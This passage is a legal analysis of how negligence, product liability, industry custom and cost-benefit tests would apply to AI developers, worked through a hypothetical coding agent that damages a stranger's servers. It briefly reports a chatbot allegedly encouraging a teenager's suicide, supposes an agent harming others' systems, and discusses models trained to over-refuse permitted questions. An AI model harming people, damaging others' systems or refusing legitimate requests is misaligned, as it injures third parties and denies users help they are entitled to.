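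A directive does not bind private companies directly, so if a state misses the deadline, an injured person has to sue under the old national law. Judges must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as its wording allows, but that wording may not let them treat software as a product. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) notes that even in states that meet the deadline, court decisions will take some time to clarify the new rules, because the rules apply only to new products.

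### After release

A manufacturer has to keep learning about its product after selling it. In *Feldman*, the court said that what a company learns later may oblige it to take reasonable steps to notify its customers. Feldman's father, a doctor, might still have had samples when the manufacturer, Lederle, learned of the danger, so Lederle had to warn at least the doctors it had directly solicited.

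German courts treat monitoring as a separate duty. In a 1986 case, a motorcyclist had died after fitting another company's handlebar fairing. The Bundesgerichtshof held that a motorcycle manufacturer must also watch for dangers from accessories that riders combine with its machines. American states are split on whether manufacturers must warn about other companies' parts. In *Whelan*, the New Jersey court required manufacturers to warn about asbestos replacement parts that other companies supplied, but only because their own products needed such parts to work. An AI agent depends heavily on tools and software that its developer did not write, so under the German approach the developer should monitor how the agent behaves with the tools that users commonly connect to it. The 2024 directive similarly requires courts to consider the foreseeable effect of other products used alongside the one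 in question.

In 2008 the Bundesgerichtshof held that a manufacturer of nursing beds did not generally have to pay for refitting beds it had already sold if a warning would protect people adequately. That reasoning is weaker for software because the developer of a hosted model can correct it for every user at once, whereas refitting beds costs money for each one. A warning to users also does not protect third parties whose systems the model might damage.

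### Whether liability discourages looking

Developers might argue that nobody could have predicted what their model did. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil thinks this argument would often defeat a negligence claim, because a court could not name a precaution that would have prevented the behaviour. Ramakrishnan disagrees in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), arguing that releasing a model despite a substantial risk of unpredictable harm can itself be careless, just as a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too dangerous for anyone to take. He found no case in which an AI developer had argued that its model's behaviour was unpredictable. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns that jurors may treat unexpected AI conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards.

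Developers have instead pointed to their testing in their defense. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, alleges that OpenAI's chatbot encouraged him and that the company cut months of planned safety evaluation to one week. OpenAI answered that it had tested thoroughly before release, including "state-of-the-art testing regarding user mental health".

Ramakrishnan worries more about the harm liability can do. A company that investigates its product creates evidence that the product can cause harm and that the company knew. Evidence of harm helps a claimant prove causation, and evidence that the company knew may lead to punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation as punishment. A company that expects lawsuits therefore has a reason not to test and, if it finds something worrying, not to investigate further or tell anyone. Bad publicity has a similar effect, but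 liability strengthens it.

The problem is familiar from toxic chemicals, but Ramakrishnan thinks it is worse in AI. Regulators in other dangerous industries can demand tests and disclosure, but frontier AI developers in the United States face much less of this. They also hold most of the expertise and information needed to understand the risks. Strict liability would not solve the problem and might make it worse. Suppose a developer can either offer a model through its own servers, which log what users do, or publish the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it. If criminals use the published version in a cyberattack, their victims may never be able to prove which model was involved. Publishing the weights is riskier, but in this respect it is legally safer for the developer. Under negligence law, the developer at least has to weigh that advantage against the chance that a jury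 will find the release careless, but under strict liability nothing offsets it.

The traditional reply is constructive knowledge. Under *Feldman*, a company gains little by refusing to look, because the court holds it to what reasonable research would have revealed. This works when outsiders can reconstruct what a test would have shown, as doctors could with tetracycline. It works less well when only the developer can examine the model and may have retired it before the trial. Even where the court finds constructive knowledge, a company that didn't look can still pay less than one that knew of the danger, because constructive knowledge is enough for compensation, but punitive damages usually require something worse, such as reckless indifference to other people's safety.

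To discourage developers from remaining ignorant of harm, Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could add extra damages if a developer that wrongfully injured someone had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident, or had not hired independent investigators. After a catastrophe, directors who had not hired such investigators could be personally liable. He doubts that this would be enough, because any liability for harm gives a company some reason not to find out about the harm. He concludes that the law must require developers to investigate and to let independent parties check their work. In 2024 he argued in the Wall Street Journal that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged, but he now thinks they are emerging.

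Mandatory testing seems the best of these answers, because it prevents a company from staying ignorant by choosing not to test. His argument therefore has less force in the EU, where the AI Act already requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them. But a testing rule works best for dangers its drafters anticipated. For other dangers, regulators still depend on developers to volunteer what they find.

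Protected reporting addresses that gap. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report near misses to NASA in confidence, and the aviation regulator generally does not use the reports to punish unintentional violations. A 2005 federal statute keeps hospitals' reports to patient safety organisations out of most lawsuits. Protecting reports takes evidence away from injured people, but the hospital statute limits the loss by leaving the original medical records available to the courts. A comparable rule for AI could protect a developer's analysis of a near miss while leaving the model's logs open to claimants. It would complement statutes that make developers report serious incidents, because companies will write franker reports if claimants cannot use them.

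### The unused test in the practice case

In the practice case, researchers published a new test six months before release and no company adopted it. The developer could hardly deny knowing that coding agents can damage computers. The parties would argue over whether it should have known of this particular danger.

In an American negligence case, the stranger would argue that an expert developer reads research on its own kind of product, and that six months is ample time to read a paper. This is a convincing argument that the developer should have known about the test, but it doesn't establish that the developer had to run it. On Choi's account, reasonable care probably did not require such a new method. The paper's results may therefore matter more than its method. If the paper reported that similar agents had damaged servers during the test, the developer had notice of the danger and needed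 to respond somehow, perhaps with tighter permissions or the outside evaluation that two rivals were already buying.

The same paper would hurt the developer's case more under the EU directive, assuming the directive covers the stranger's kind of loss. The development risk defence depends on what advanced and accessible knowledge made discoverable, so it fails if the test would have exposed the fault, even though no company used the test. A test can therefore defeat the defence even when it is too new for reasonable care to require it. The developer would have to prove that neither this test nor any other accessible method would have found the fault, and it might then face Burton's argument that the risk was known anyway.

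If the researchers had published six months after release, the original decision would be easier to defend against a negligence claim. But the developer would have kept the agent running after the paper came out, much as Lederle kept selling Declomycin in 1963. Under the directive, the later knowledge would probably count too, because the developer still controlled the agent.

The most damaging evidence would be an internal email showing that staff had read the paper, expected the agent to fail and decided not to run the test. That would prove actual knowledge and might justify punitive damages. A developer whose staff never read such papers would have no such email, and Ramakrishnan worries that this gives developers an incentive not to read them. His proposed extra damages for failing to hire independent investigators could apply to this developer, since it skipped the outside evaluation.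 He also proposes penalties for failing to use a precaution that a comparable developer uses, if the harm is catastrophic. Those might also apply to skipping the evaluation, but not to skipping the new test, which nobody had adopted.

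## What other developers do, and when that is not enough

A developer that knew or should have known of a danger can still argue that it took the same precautions as its competitors. In an ordinary negligence case, either side can use a trade's custom as evidence, but the jury doesn't have to accept that custom as the standard of care. Doctors have had more protection, because courts in England and much of the United States have let the medical profession's own practice decide whether a doctor was careless. If courts treated AI developers the same way, a handful of companies could set their own legal standard.

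### A shower door and two tugs

In July 1976, the glass bathtub door in Vincent Trimarco's New York apartment shattered as he slid it open, cutting him badly. The door was ordinary glass, though it looked just like safety glass. Trimarco presented evidence that shatterproof bathroom glass had been in common use since the early 1950s. The landlord's managing agent agreed that, since at least 1965, landlords who had to install or replace shower glass customarily used plastic or safety glass. A jury awarded Trimarco $240,000, but an intermediate court dismissed the case because nobody had warned the landlord about the door.

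In *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), reprinted in Open Casebook's *Supplemental Chapters*, New York's highest court held that following an accepted practice may establish due care, and that ignoring one may establish liability if someone is hurt as a result. The practice must be fairly well defined within the same business, so that the defendant knew of it or had no good excuse for not knowing, but it need not be universal. The court found custom persuasive because it reflects the experience of many people, shows that a precaution works in practice, and gives others a chance to learn of it.

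It is never conclusive, though, because customs "run the gamut of merit like everything else". The evidence in Trimarco's case was about new glass, and the jury still had to decide whether the spread of cheap safety glass had made an old door unreasonable. A developer that keeps an older model in service while its rivals test their new ones more thoroughly would face much the same question. (Trimarco had to go through a second trial anyway. The first judge had told the jury about a statute that required safety glass only in new installations.)

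In *The T.J. Hooper*, the best-known case on custom, the tugs *Hooper* and *Montrose* were each towing three coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, towards New York in March 1928. They passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered, around midnight in fair weather. Before noon the next day the wind had risen to a gale, and the last barge in each tow sprang a leak and later sank.

The weather bureau at Arlington broadcast a forecast every morning and evening. Four other tows had taken shelter behind the breakwater that afternoon, partly because of the morning forecast. The evening forecast predicted stronger winds. The masters of the *Hooper* and the *Montrose* heard neither, because the only radios on board were their own and didn't work. The master of the *Montrose* testified that he would certainly have put in if he had heard a forecast like the evening one.

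The trial judge held the tugs unseaworthy because they had no working radios. According to Quimbee's *The T.J. Hooper*, a study guide for law students, a witness for the tug owner testified that 90% of coastal tugs carried radios, and the evidence suggested that the practice was almost universal. If so, the case resembles Trimarco's, because in both the defendant had fallen behind the usual practice in its trade.

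Hand (1932), writing for the federal appeals court, reached the same result but saw the facts differently. Only one towing company supplied its tugs with radios, and the rest relied on their crews, so the owners had no general custom of equipping their tugs. Both accounts could be true, because most tugs may well have had a radio aboard, as the two tugs in this case did, without the owner buying it or checking that it worked. Similarly, engineers at an AI company might informally run a test that no company policy requires.

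The tug owner's best argument was that most of the industry had not adopted radios. Hand answered that prudent conduct is usually common practice, but that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". He said that courts ultimately decide what care requires, and that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

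Lawyers constantly quote those sentences, but the decision did not depend on them. Some tugs had radios and some did not, and Hand thought that where some people in a trade considered a device necessary, a court could at least say that "they were right, and the others too slack". A receiver was cheap and reasonably reliable, and a tug towing half a mile of heavy barges could hardly manoeuvre once a storm arrived. The case is therefore strong authority for siding with the careful members of a divided trade, but much weaker authority for condemning a whole trade when all its members omit the same precaution.

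### The glaucoma test that nobody gave

In 1974 a court found eye doctors negligent for following a practice that their whole profession shared. Barbara Helling first saw the doctors in 1959 for short-sightedness, and from 1963 she returned repeatedly with complaints that they blamed on her contact lenses. In October 1968 one of them measured her eye pressure for the first time and found glaucoma, a disease in which pressure damages the optic nerve, often with few symptoms until the loss is irreversible. She was 32 and had essentially lost her peripheral vision. Experts on both sides agreed that ophthalmologists did not routinely test patients under 40. One defendant put the incidence in that age group at about one in 25,000 or less, compared with 2 or 3% of people over 40.

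The jury found for the doctors. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Washington Supreme Court reversed, and Hunter's opinion declared the doctors negligent without leaving the question to another jury. Hunter reasoned that the test was simple, harmless and relatively inexpensive, and that the one patient in 25,000 was entitled to the same protection as older patients. He quoted the passage about universal disregard from *The T.J. Hooper* and applied it literally. According to Pearson's *The Role of Custom in Medical Malpractice Cases*, no American court had directly rejected the medical custom rule before 1974.

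Hunter's opinion leaves out what it would cost to test some 25,000 young patients for each case found and how many healthy people the test would wrongly alarm.

Washington's legislature responded in 1975. According to a committee report, the original bill would have restored the law as it stood before *Helling* by measuring doctors against the skill and care "practiced" by others in their profession. The legislature changed "practiced" to "possessed" before passing the bill. Four years later the same court heard the case of Elisabeth Gates, who had gone nearly blind while an eye clinic did not run two further glaucoma tests that were simple and free of risk. In *Gates v. Jensen*, Horowitz (1979) held that the new wording left the *Helling* rule in force, because ophthalmologists possessed the skill to run those tests whether or not they usually did.

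Dolliver, dissenting, thought this defeated the statute's purpose. He was probably right about what the bill's sponsors wanted, although the word was changed. The distinction is useful for AI, where the leading companies can run many more tests than they do.

*Helling* never became the general rule. A comment in the latest American restatement of malpractice law treats it as a heavily criticized anomaly, according to Healthcare Perspectives Blog's *A New Standard of Care for Medical Liability* (2025).

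### Why courts defer to doctors

English law took the opposite approach. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), about a patient who suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy, Mr Justice McNair told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that "a responsible body" of doctors skilled in that field accepts as proper. This holds even if other doctors disagree, and the defendant does not have to show that most of the profession accepts the practice.

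In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), two-year-old Patrick Bolitho was in hospital with breathing trouble and had two alarming episodes in one afternoon. The senior registrar, Dr Horn, did not come or make sure a deputy did. After a third episode his heart stopped, and he suffered severe brain damage and later died. The health authority admitted that Dr Horn should have attended. But attending would have saved Patrick only if she had also put a tube into his airway, and she said she would not have done so.

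The judge therefore had to decide whether leaving out the tube would itself have been negligent. Five experts said any competent doctor would have intubated, and three said intubation would have been inappropriate. The judge had doubts about the three but felt he could not substitute his own view for that of medical experts, so the family lost. The House of Lords agreed. It added that a judge may reject expert opinion that "cannot be logically supported at all", but expected this to happen very rarely.

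*Hucks v Cole* (1968) is one of the rare examples. A doctor did not give penicillin to a patient with a skin infection that he knew could lead to blood poisoning, and several distinguished doctors testified that they would have done the same. The Court of Appeal still upheld the finding of negligence. Lord Justice Sachs said that courts must look hard at a gap in professional practice when doctors know it exposes people to grave danger, particularly if they could close it easily and cheaply.

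*The Bolam Test Lives On* (1998) objects that if the judge in *Bolitho* had ruled for the family, he would have been choosing between two groups of experts, as judges do in every other kind of case, rather than acting as a doctor himself. It also points out that the other example the Lords gave of a court rejecting professional practice concerned solicitors, whose work judges understand much better. Both criticisms seem fair.

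English courts no longer defer to the medical profession on a doctor's duty to advise patients. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court held that the *Bolam* test no longer governs that duty, as *Medical negligence and disclosure of alternative treatments* (2024) recounts. But courts still use the test to decide which alternative treatments are reasonable enough that a doctor must mention them, according to Crown Office Chambers' *McCulloch* (2023).

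American courts once held doctors to ordinary reasonable care but later let the profession set its own standard. Peters (2024), in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care*, traces this change to the profession's rising status in the twentieth century. Courts reasoned that lay jurors cannot judge medical methods and that doctors will put their patients' welfare ahead of their own income. The Arizona Supreme Court used the second reason in a case against Volkswagen to explain why doctors can set their own standard and car engineers cannot.

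Peters thinks that neither the trust nor the custom deserves that much weight. Doctors who own an X-ray facility order far more X-rays than those who do not. Good methods also spread slowly. Fifteen years after a major study showed the value of strict glucose control in diabetes, only one patient in four was getting the recommended number of tests each year. And expert witnesses seldom know what share of their colleagues would have done what the defendant did, so a rule based on custom often rests on guesses about the custom.

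Many states have moved away from treating medical custom as decisive. By 2000 roughly 40% used the language of reasonable care, though Peters warns that an exact count is nearly impossible because many states' decisions conflict. In May 2024 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars whose restatements of the law often influence courts, approved a new definition of reasonable medical care. It requires the care that similar providers regard as *competent*, and in some cases lets juries override customary practice that falls short of that. Courts do not have to follow a restatement, so custom remains decisive in some states.

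### Whether AI developers should count as professionals

Choi raises the possibility of judging AI developers by customary care, as courts have judged doctors and lawyers. AI practices change quickly and differ between companies and uses, so a single standard of reasonableness may be hard to find. Customary care would allow several approaches at once, and courts could still find negligence in conduct that nobody defends. Experts would testify in court about what the industry does, which would make its practices less secret. Choi suggests compiling lists of the worst AI practices, as some bodies have begun to do in cybersecurity.

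But Choi also gives reasons to think that the ordinary standard could work. Commercial developers use broadly similar methods, and their community is small and hard to enter, so they may come to agree on good practice. So far, however, attempts at AI standards have been vague, and experts do not agree on how to measure the qualities they want.

The two approaches differ most when members of a trade disagree about a precaution. In *The T.J. Hooper*, disagreement about radios counted against the tug owner because it showed that some people had thought them necessary. In *Bolitho*, disagreement about intubation helped the health authority avoid liability. Under a customary care standard, disagreement among AI developers would help a defendant instead of counting against it, and developers currently disagree about a great deal.

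The traditional reasons for deference apply poorly to AI developers. Jurors know little about language models, but they also know little about car design, and courts let them judge carmakers with the help of experts. The trust argument is even weaker, because a developer is much more like a carmaker than a doctor. A doctor owes loyalty to the patient, while a developer may harm strangers who never chose its product, and it competes for customers who mostly want a more capable one.

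A better argument about innovation is that allowing several schools of thought protects a company whose safety methods are unusual but respectable. Yet Peters observes that under a custom rule, doctors have found it safer to do what other doctors did, even when those methods were discredited, than to adopt something better.

Professional status would also have drawbacks for developers. Choi notes that the usual limit on negligence claims for lost profits does not apply to professional malpractice. AI professionals would probably need a type of malpractice insurance that does not yet exist. Many commentators would also require licences, although Choi is not convinced that a profession needs them. The case for deference seems weak, at least until developers have something like a profession's training, discipline and duties to the people they affect.

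### Custom among a handful of companies

Under the ordinary rule, a court still has to establish what the custom is. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety customs and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. They had in mind companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. With so few firms, one company's change of policy can turn a minority practice into a majority one.

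Custom among frontier developers is better evidence of what a company could have done than of what is good enough, because only some of the New York court's reasons for trusting custom apply well to so small a trade. Five companies' practice does not reflect the experience of many, particularly if they hire from one another and copy one another's documents. But if even one company runs a test before release, that shows the test is practical, and if it publishes its method, the others have had a chance to learn of it.

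Most of the public evidence comes from safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework sets out in advance which dangers a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. A system card (some companies call it a model card) reports the tests the company ran on a particular model. A framework is good evidence that the company foresaw a danger and thought a precaution possible, but it does not establish that anyone took it. A system card comes closer to proving what the company did, though the company writes it and chooses what to include.

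The *AI Safety Index* published in July 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared seven developers. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantial testing for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological or cyber attacks. The other four were Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. Whether such testing was an industry custom depends on whether those four count as part of the industry.

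Publishing a system card was closer to settled practice. When xAI released Grok 4 without one in July 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the company for doing less than other developers, and xAI published one the following month. A claimant could cite that criticism as strong evidence of a custom. But Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March some weeks before publishing its model card, so even the leading companies did not follow the practice consistently.

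There is less evidence about outside evaluation. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of tests that each had run on the other's models. The tests show that competitors can evaluate one another's systems, but they are poor evidence of a custom of outside evaluation *before* release, because the models were already in use. A court would need to know what companies were doing when the defendant released its model, and a survey done even a year earlier could mislead it.

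A company's own policy may be stricter than anything its rivals do, and a claimant will naturally try to use it against the company. American courts usually admit such policies as evidence but do not let them set the standard. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a customer had slipped on a puddle at a store, and the trial judge told the jury that the store's manuals showed what Wal-Mart recognised as ordinary care. The Indiana Supreme Court ordered a new trial because a company may ask more of its staff than the law does, and courts should not discourage it from doing so. The same conclusion follows from *Vaughan v. Menlove*. A defendant's own opinion of what care requires does not set the legal standard, so a company's stricter policy should not by itself make it liable.

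If a jury hears that an AI developer promised a test and then skipped it to meet a launch date, it will probably hold that against the developer. The promise also makes it hard to argue that the danger was unforeseeable or the test impractical. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer to promise less, which would leave the public and other companies knowing less about good practice.

Competition could make customary practice less careful. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that one company's irresponsible practices may spread because they weaken other companies' incentives to take care. In its April 2025 safety framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the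 other developer's.

*The T.J. Hooper* offers some protection if developers all drop a precaution, because an industry cannot set its own legal standard. Old system cards show that the precaution is still feasible, since developers used to take it. A company could reasonably answer that it dropped a test because the test turned out to be useless. It would have a much weaker defense if it said only that its competitors had stopped too.

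### Two rivals out of four

In the practice case, two of the developer's four rivals commission outside evaluations. The stranger therefore could not easily show the kind of fairly well-defined practice that Trimarco had, and the developer cannot claim that the industry has settled on doing without outside evaluations.

This is close to the tug case, where a court could say that the careful companies were right. But the number of companies alone would not decide it. The stranger should find out why two rivals pay for the evaluation, and whether they sell similar agents with similar access to other people's computers. The developer should find out what the other two do instead. If they run equally searching tests in-house, the trade is divided about who should do the testing. If they do nothing comparable, their example does very little to help the developer. The tug owner also lost over a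 cheap device, but this evaluation costs $20 million, so the stranger still has to show that it was worth the money.

The stranger also needs evidence, similar to the testimony of the *Montrose*'s master, that the developer would have changed or delayed the agent because of the evaluation's results. Otherwise the evaluation would not have protected the servers, just as a forecast would not have helped a captain who ignored it.

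If a court applied *Bolam* to AI developers, the advantage would shift to the developer. It could call engineers from the two rivals that skip outside evaluation, and would probably win if they gave a logical reason for skipping it. The stranger would have to argue, as in *Hucks v Cole*, that the companies were knowingly running a grave risk with no proper excuse. That would be hard if the companies' in-house testing was serious.

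The stranger would have a harder case under either approach with the newer test, which no company uses. Only *Helling* and the sentence about universal disregard support a claim that the whole trade was careless. But the test in *Helling* was a familiar one that eye doctors already gave to everyone over 40, while the newer test had been public for only six months.

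## Whether the precaution was worth its cost

Courts decide whether reasonable care required a precaution by weighing its cost against the harm it would probably have prevented, so developers don't have to take every precaution that would make a model safer. American lawyers usually describe this comparison with a formula that Judge Learned Hand wrote in a case about a sunken barge, fifteen years after he decided the tugboat radio case. British safety law uses a similar comparison but can require companies to spend more than the benefit is worth.

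### The barge with nobody aboard

On 4 January 1944 the *Anna C*, a barge carrying flour, lay at a Manhattan pier with five more barges tied outside it. The tug *Carroll* came to collect another barge nearby and had to cast off a line that blocked the way. Two men from the tug first checked the *Anna C*'s moorings and adjusted them until they were satisfied. Soon after they cast off the line, the moorings failed and all six barges drifted away together. The *Anna C* hit a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole near the bottom of the barge, and the barge sank. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking. The bargee, whose job was to look after it, had gone ashore the evening before.

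The court held the tug's owner and the company that had chartered it responsible for the breakaway. It then had to decide whether the barge's owner, Conners Marine, should bear part of the loss for leaving the barge unattended. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, went through a century of decisions about absent bargees and found no general rule. Hand explained that there could not be one, because an owner's duty depends on three variables: the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is negligent if the burden is smaller than the probability multiplied by the injury:

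B < P × L

Hand put no numbers into the formula. He reasoned that a storm or a crowded harbour increases the danger, but that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison", and he has to go ashore sometimes. In the short days of January, when barges were constantly being moved in and out in wartime traffic, it was fair to expect someone on board during daylight working hours. This bargee had been away for 21 hours and had made up a story to explain it. Conners recovered all its losses from the collision but only two-thirds of its losses from the sinking.

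### Comparing one step at a time

Taken literally, the formula sets the cost of a precaution against the whole expected loss. But few precautions remove a whole risk, and on Hand's own account this one would not have. The tug's men would have ignored any protest from the bargee, so the barges would have broken loose anyway. His presence would only have prevented the sinking. The right comparison is between the extra cost of a precaution and the expected loss that it removes:

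extra cost < expected loss without the precaution − expected loss with it

The difference matters when a company can choose between several levels of safety. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer whose model might cause a catastrophe with a loss of $200 billion. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and cuts the risk from 2% to 1%. An advanced one costs $50 million and cuts it to 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and cuts it to 0.1%. The table adds a smaller loss for comparison.

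| Programme | Extra cost over the level below | Expected loss removed, if the catastrophe costs $200 billion | Expected loss removed, if it costs $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $40 million | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $150 million | $800 million | $20 million |

If the potential loss is $200 billion, every step is easily worth taking. If it is $5 billion, only the basic programme is. A court that compared only totals in the second case would wrongly conclude that the advanced programme was also worth its cost, because it costs $50 million and reduces expected loss by $75 million. But the last $40 million of that spending reduces expected loss by only $25 million.

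The same reasoning can work against a developer. A company that has spent $200 million on safety may still have been careless if it skipped a further step that would have cost very little and removed a substantial risk.

### Safer designs in product cases

In product liability cases, American courts make a similar comparison, called the risk-utility test. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering*, decided by California's Supreme Court in 1978, a worker was operating a high-lift loader on sloping ground when it began to tip. He jumped off, and falling lumber hit him. He argued that the loader should have had safety features such as outriggers, side supports that stop a machine from toppling.

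The court gave claimants two ways to prove that a design is defective. They can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Or they can show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury considers how likely and how serious the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what drawbacks it would have had for users.

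The American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law makes design defects harder for claimants to prove. Under section 2(b), a design is defective if a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without it. The claimant normally has to prove that such a design existed. A comment allows an exception where a product is so dangerous and so useless that nobody should sell it in any form.

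*Operational Agency* (2026) treats this test as the working version of Hand's formula. It lists content filters, human oversight and limits on creating further agents among the possible precautions for an AI system. It also suggests that a system's internal risk assessments could supply the probability and the size of the loss. A court should find out how often those assessments have been right before relying on them.

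The stranger in the practice case would have to argue a product claim differently from a negligence claim, because an outside evaluation is a procedure, not a design. The alternative design might be an agent that asks a person for permission before changing anything on a computer its user does not own. The developer could probably build that for far less than $20 million, but the agent would be slower and less useful, and the jury would consider those drawbacks too. The claim also depends on the court treating the agent as a product. According to Ramakrishnan, the trial court in *Garcia* treated a chatbot as one.

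### Gross disproportion

*Edwards v National Coal Board*, an English case from 1949, concerned a miner killed when the side of an underground road collapsed. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required the mine owner to secure the roof and sides of every such road. CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017) explains that an owner who failed to do so could escape liability only by proving that preventing the breach was not "reasonably practicable".

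In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, Lord Justice Asquith said the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". Under his test, the owner is excused only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

The British test is therefore stricter in two ways. A precaution can be compulsory even if it costs more than it is worth, and the defendant must prove that the cost was excessive. If the evidence leaves the probability of harm completely unclear, an American negligence claimant is likely to lose, whereas a British company under this duty is likely to fail in its defence.

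The judges did not say how large a disproportion must be to count as gross. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, has no fixed formula either, but its inspectors use rules of thumb. The usual measure of disproportion is the cost of a precaution divided by its benefit. HSE's nuclear inspectors start from figures it gave the Sizewell B power station inquiry in 1987. By those figures, a precaution that protects workers is required unless it costs more than about 3 times its benefit. For precautions that protect the public, the factor is 2 where the risk is low and 10 where it is high.

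*HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, which HSE wrote for inspectors of major hazards such as chemical plants, uses a similar range. (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable".) The factor is at least 1, and possibly at least 2, for risks almost low enough to ignore, and at least 10 for risks almost too high to allow. Inspectors use their judgment in between. They value a life saved at about £1 million, so a precaution that costs £3 million per life saved has a factor of 3.

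HSE also requires a company to use realistic costs and to subtract any savings from the precaution. The company cannot use a cost-benefit analysis to justify doing less than established good practice. So if outside evaluation of coding agents became recognised good practice, a British developer under this duty could not skip it by showing that the costs outweighed the benefits.

### The sums in the practice case

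The outside evaluation would have cost $20 million and cut the chance of a $500 million loss from 2% to 0.5%. This would have reduced the expected loss by 1.5% of $500 million, or $7.5 million. That is much less than $20 million, so the American formula does not require the evaluation.

Under the British approach, whether the developer must pay for the evaluation depends on the factor. With a factor of 2, the developer must spend up to $15 million, which is less than the evaluation costs. With a factor of 3, it must spend up to $22.5 million, which is enough. HSE uses 3 for workers, but the stranger is a member of the public, so the factor would be 2 for a low risk and 10 for a high one. This is only a comparison, because HSE's guidance deals with danger to people, not to servers. The guidance would be more directly relevant if the agent had access to the computers of a hospital or a chemical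 plant.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If the possible loss is $5 billion, the evaluation reduces the expected loss by $75 million, and both tests require the evaluation. The American formula requires it once the possible loss exceeds about $1.3 billion.

The probability might also be wrong by a factor of ten, so the true risk could be 0.2% or 20%. In either case, the evaluation would remove three-quarters of it. The evaluation is required wherever the figure in the table is above $20 million.

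| Possible loss | Risk removed | American formula | Factor of 2 | Factor of 3 | Factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 0.15% | $0.75 million | $1.5 million | $2.25 million | $7.5 million |
| $500 million | 1.5% | $7.5 million | $15 million | $22.5 million | $75 million |
| $500 million | 15% | $75 million | $150 million | $225 million | $750 million |
| $5 billion | 0.15% | $7.5 million | $15 million | $22.5 million | $75 million |
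| $5 billion | 1.5% | $75 million | $150 million | $225 million | $750 million |
| $5 billion | 15% | $750 million | $1.5 billion | $2.25 billion | $7.5 billion |

With a $500 million loss, an honest expert could value the evaluation anywhere between $750,000 and $75 million. The developer would point to the middle estimate of $7.5 million. But if all three probabilities are equally likely, the average is $27.75 million, and under the American formula the developer must run the evaluation after all. A tenfold error adds much more at the top of the range than it takes away at the bottom, so a developer that admits it is very unsure of the risk may have to spend more than one that is confident of the middle figure.

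The parties would also argue about the $20 million cost. Part of it comes from delay, and the stranger could ask whether booking the evaluators earlier would have avoided that delay. Savings can also decide a close case. If the evaluation would have spared the developer $6 million in repairs and lost customers, its net cost is $14 million, and under the British test even a factor of 2 is enough.

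### What the figures leave out

HSE accepts that estimates of how often industrial accidents happen can be wrong by a factor of ten or more, even though chemical plants have decades of accident records, which a new AI model lacks. The skipped evaluation was one of the best ways to find out how likely the agent was to cause damage, so the developer had to decide whether the evaluation was worth its cost without knowing that probability, which is part of the formula.

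HSE handles uncertainty by requiring a sensitivity analysis, in which the company varies its assumptions and checks whether the precaution is still worth its cost. If there is good reason to think serious harm might occur, and the science is too uncertain to justify rejecting a precaution because of its cost, inspectors expect the company to take it. American negligence law has no such rule, but a jury could reach the same result by deciding that a careful developer would have found out more about the risk before release.

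After an AI agent damages servers, jurors may conclude that the damage was always likely. In AXRP's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil said that jurors should ask how large the developer should have thought the risk was when it made its decision. The way a system failed is some evidence of that, but he warned against giving it too much weight.

The formula can also leave out benefits to other people. If a delay keeps a useful agent from hospitals and small businesses, they lose those benefits, and a court that counts only the developer's $20 million understates the cost of the precaution. Ramakrishnan considers this the main reason to prefer negligence to strict liability for AI, because a strictly liable developer pays for all the harm its model does but collects only part of the benefit. Suppose people ask a model about safe doses of a common medicine, and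 a few of them use the answers to hurt themselves. Under negligence, the developer pays only if answering was unjustified, whereas a developer that pays for every such injury may train the model to refuse far more questions than it should.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, answers that governments can subsidise the benefits directly, and adds that strict liability spares courts from deciding what care requires in a highly technical field. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not help with the medicine question, because the developer would keep the money and still refuse to answer. He seems right about that, but his point is weaker for the coding agent, since nobody benefits when it damages a stranger's servers. Strict liability would not necessarily make the developer buy the evaluation either. On the original figures, the developer would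 save money by skipping the evaluation and paying for any damage, though the stranger would be compensated.

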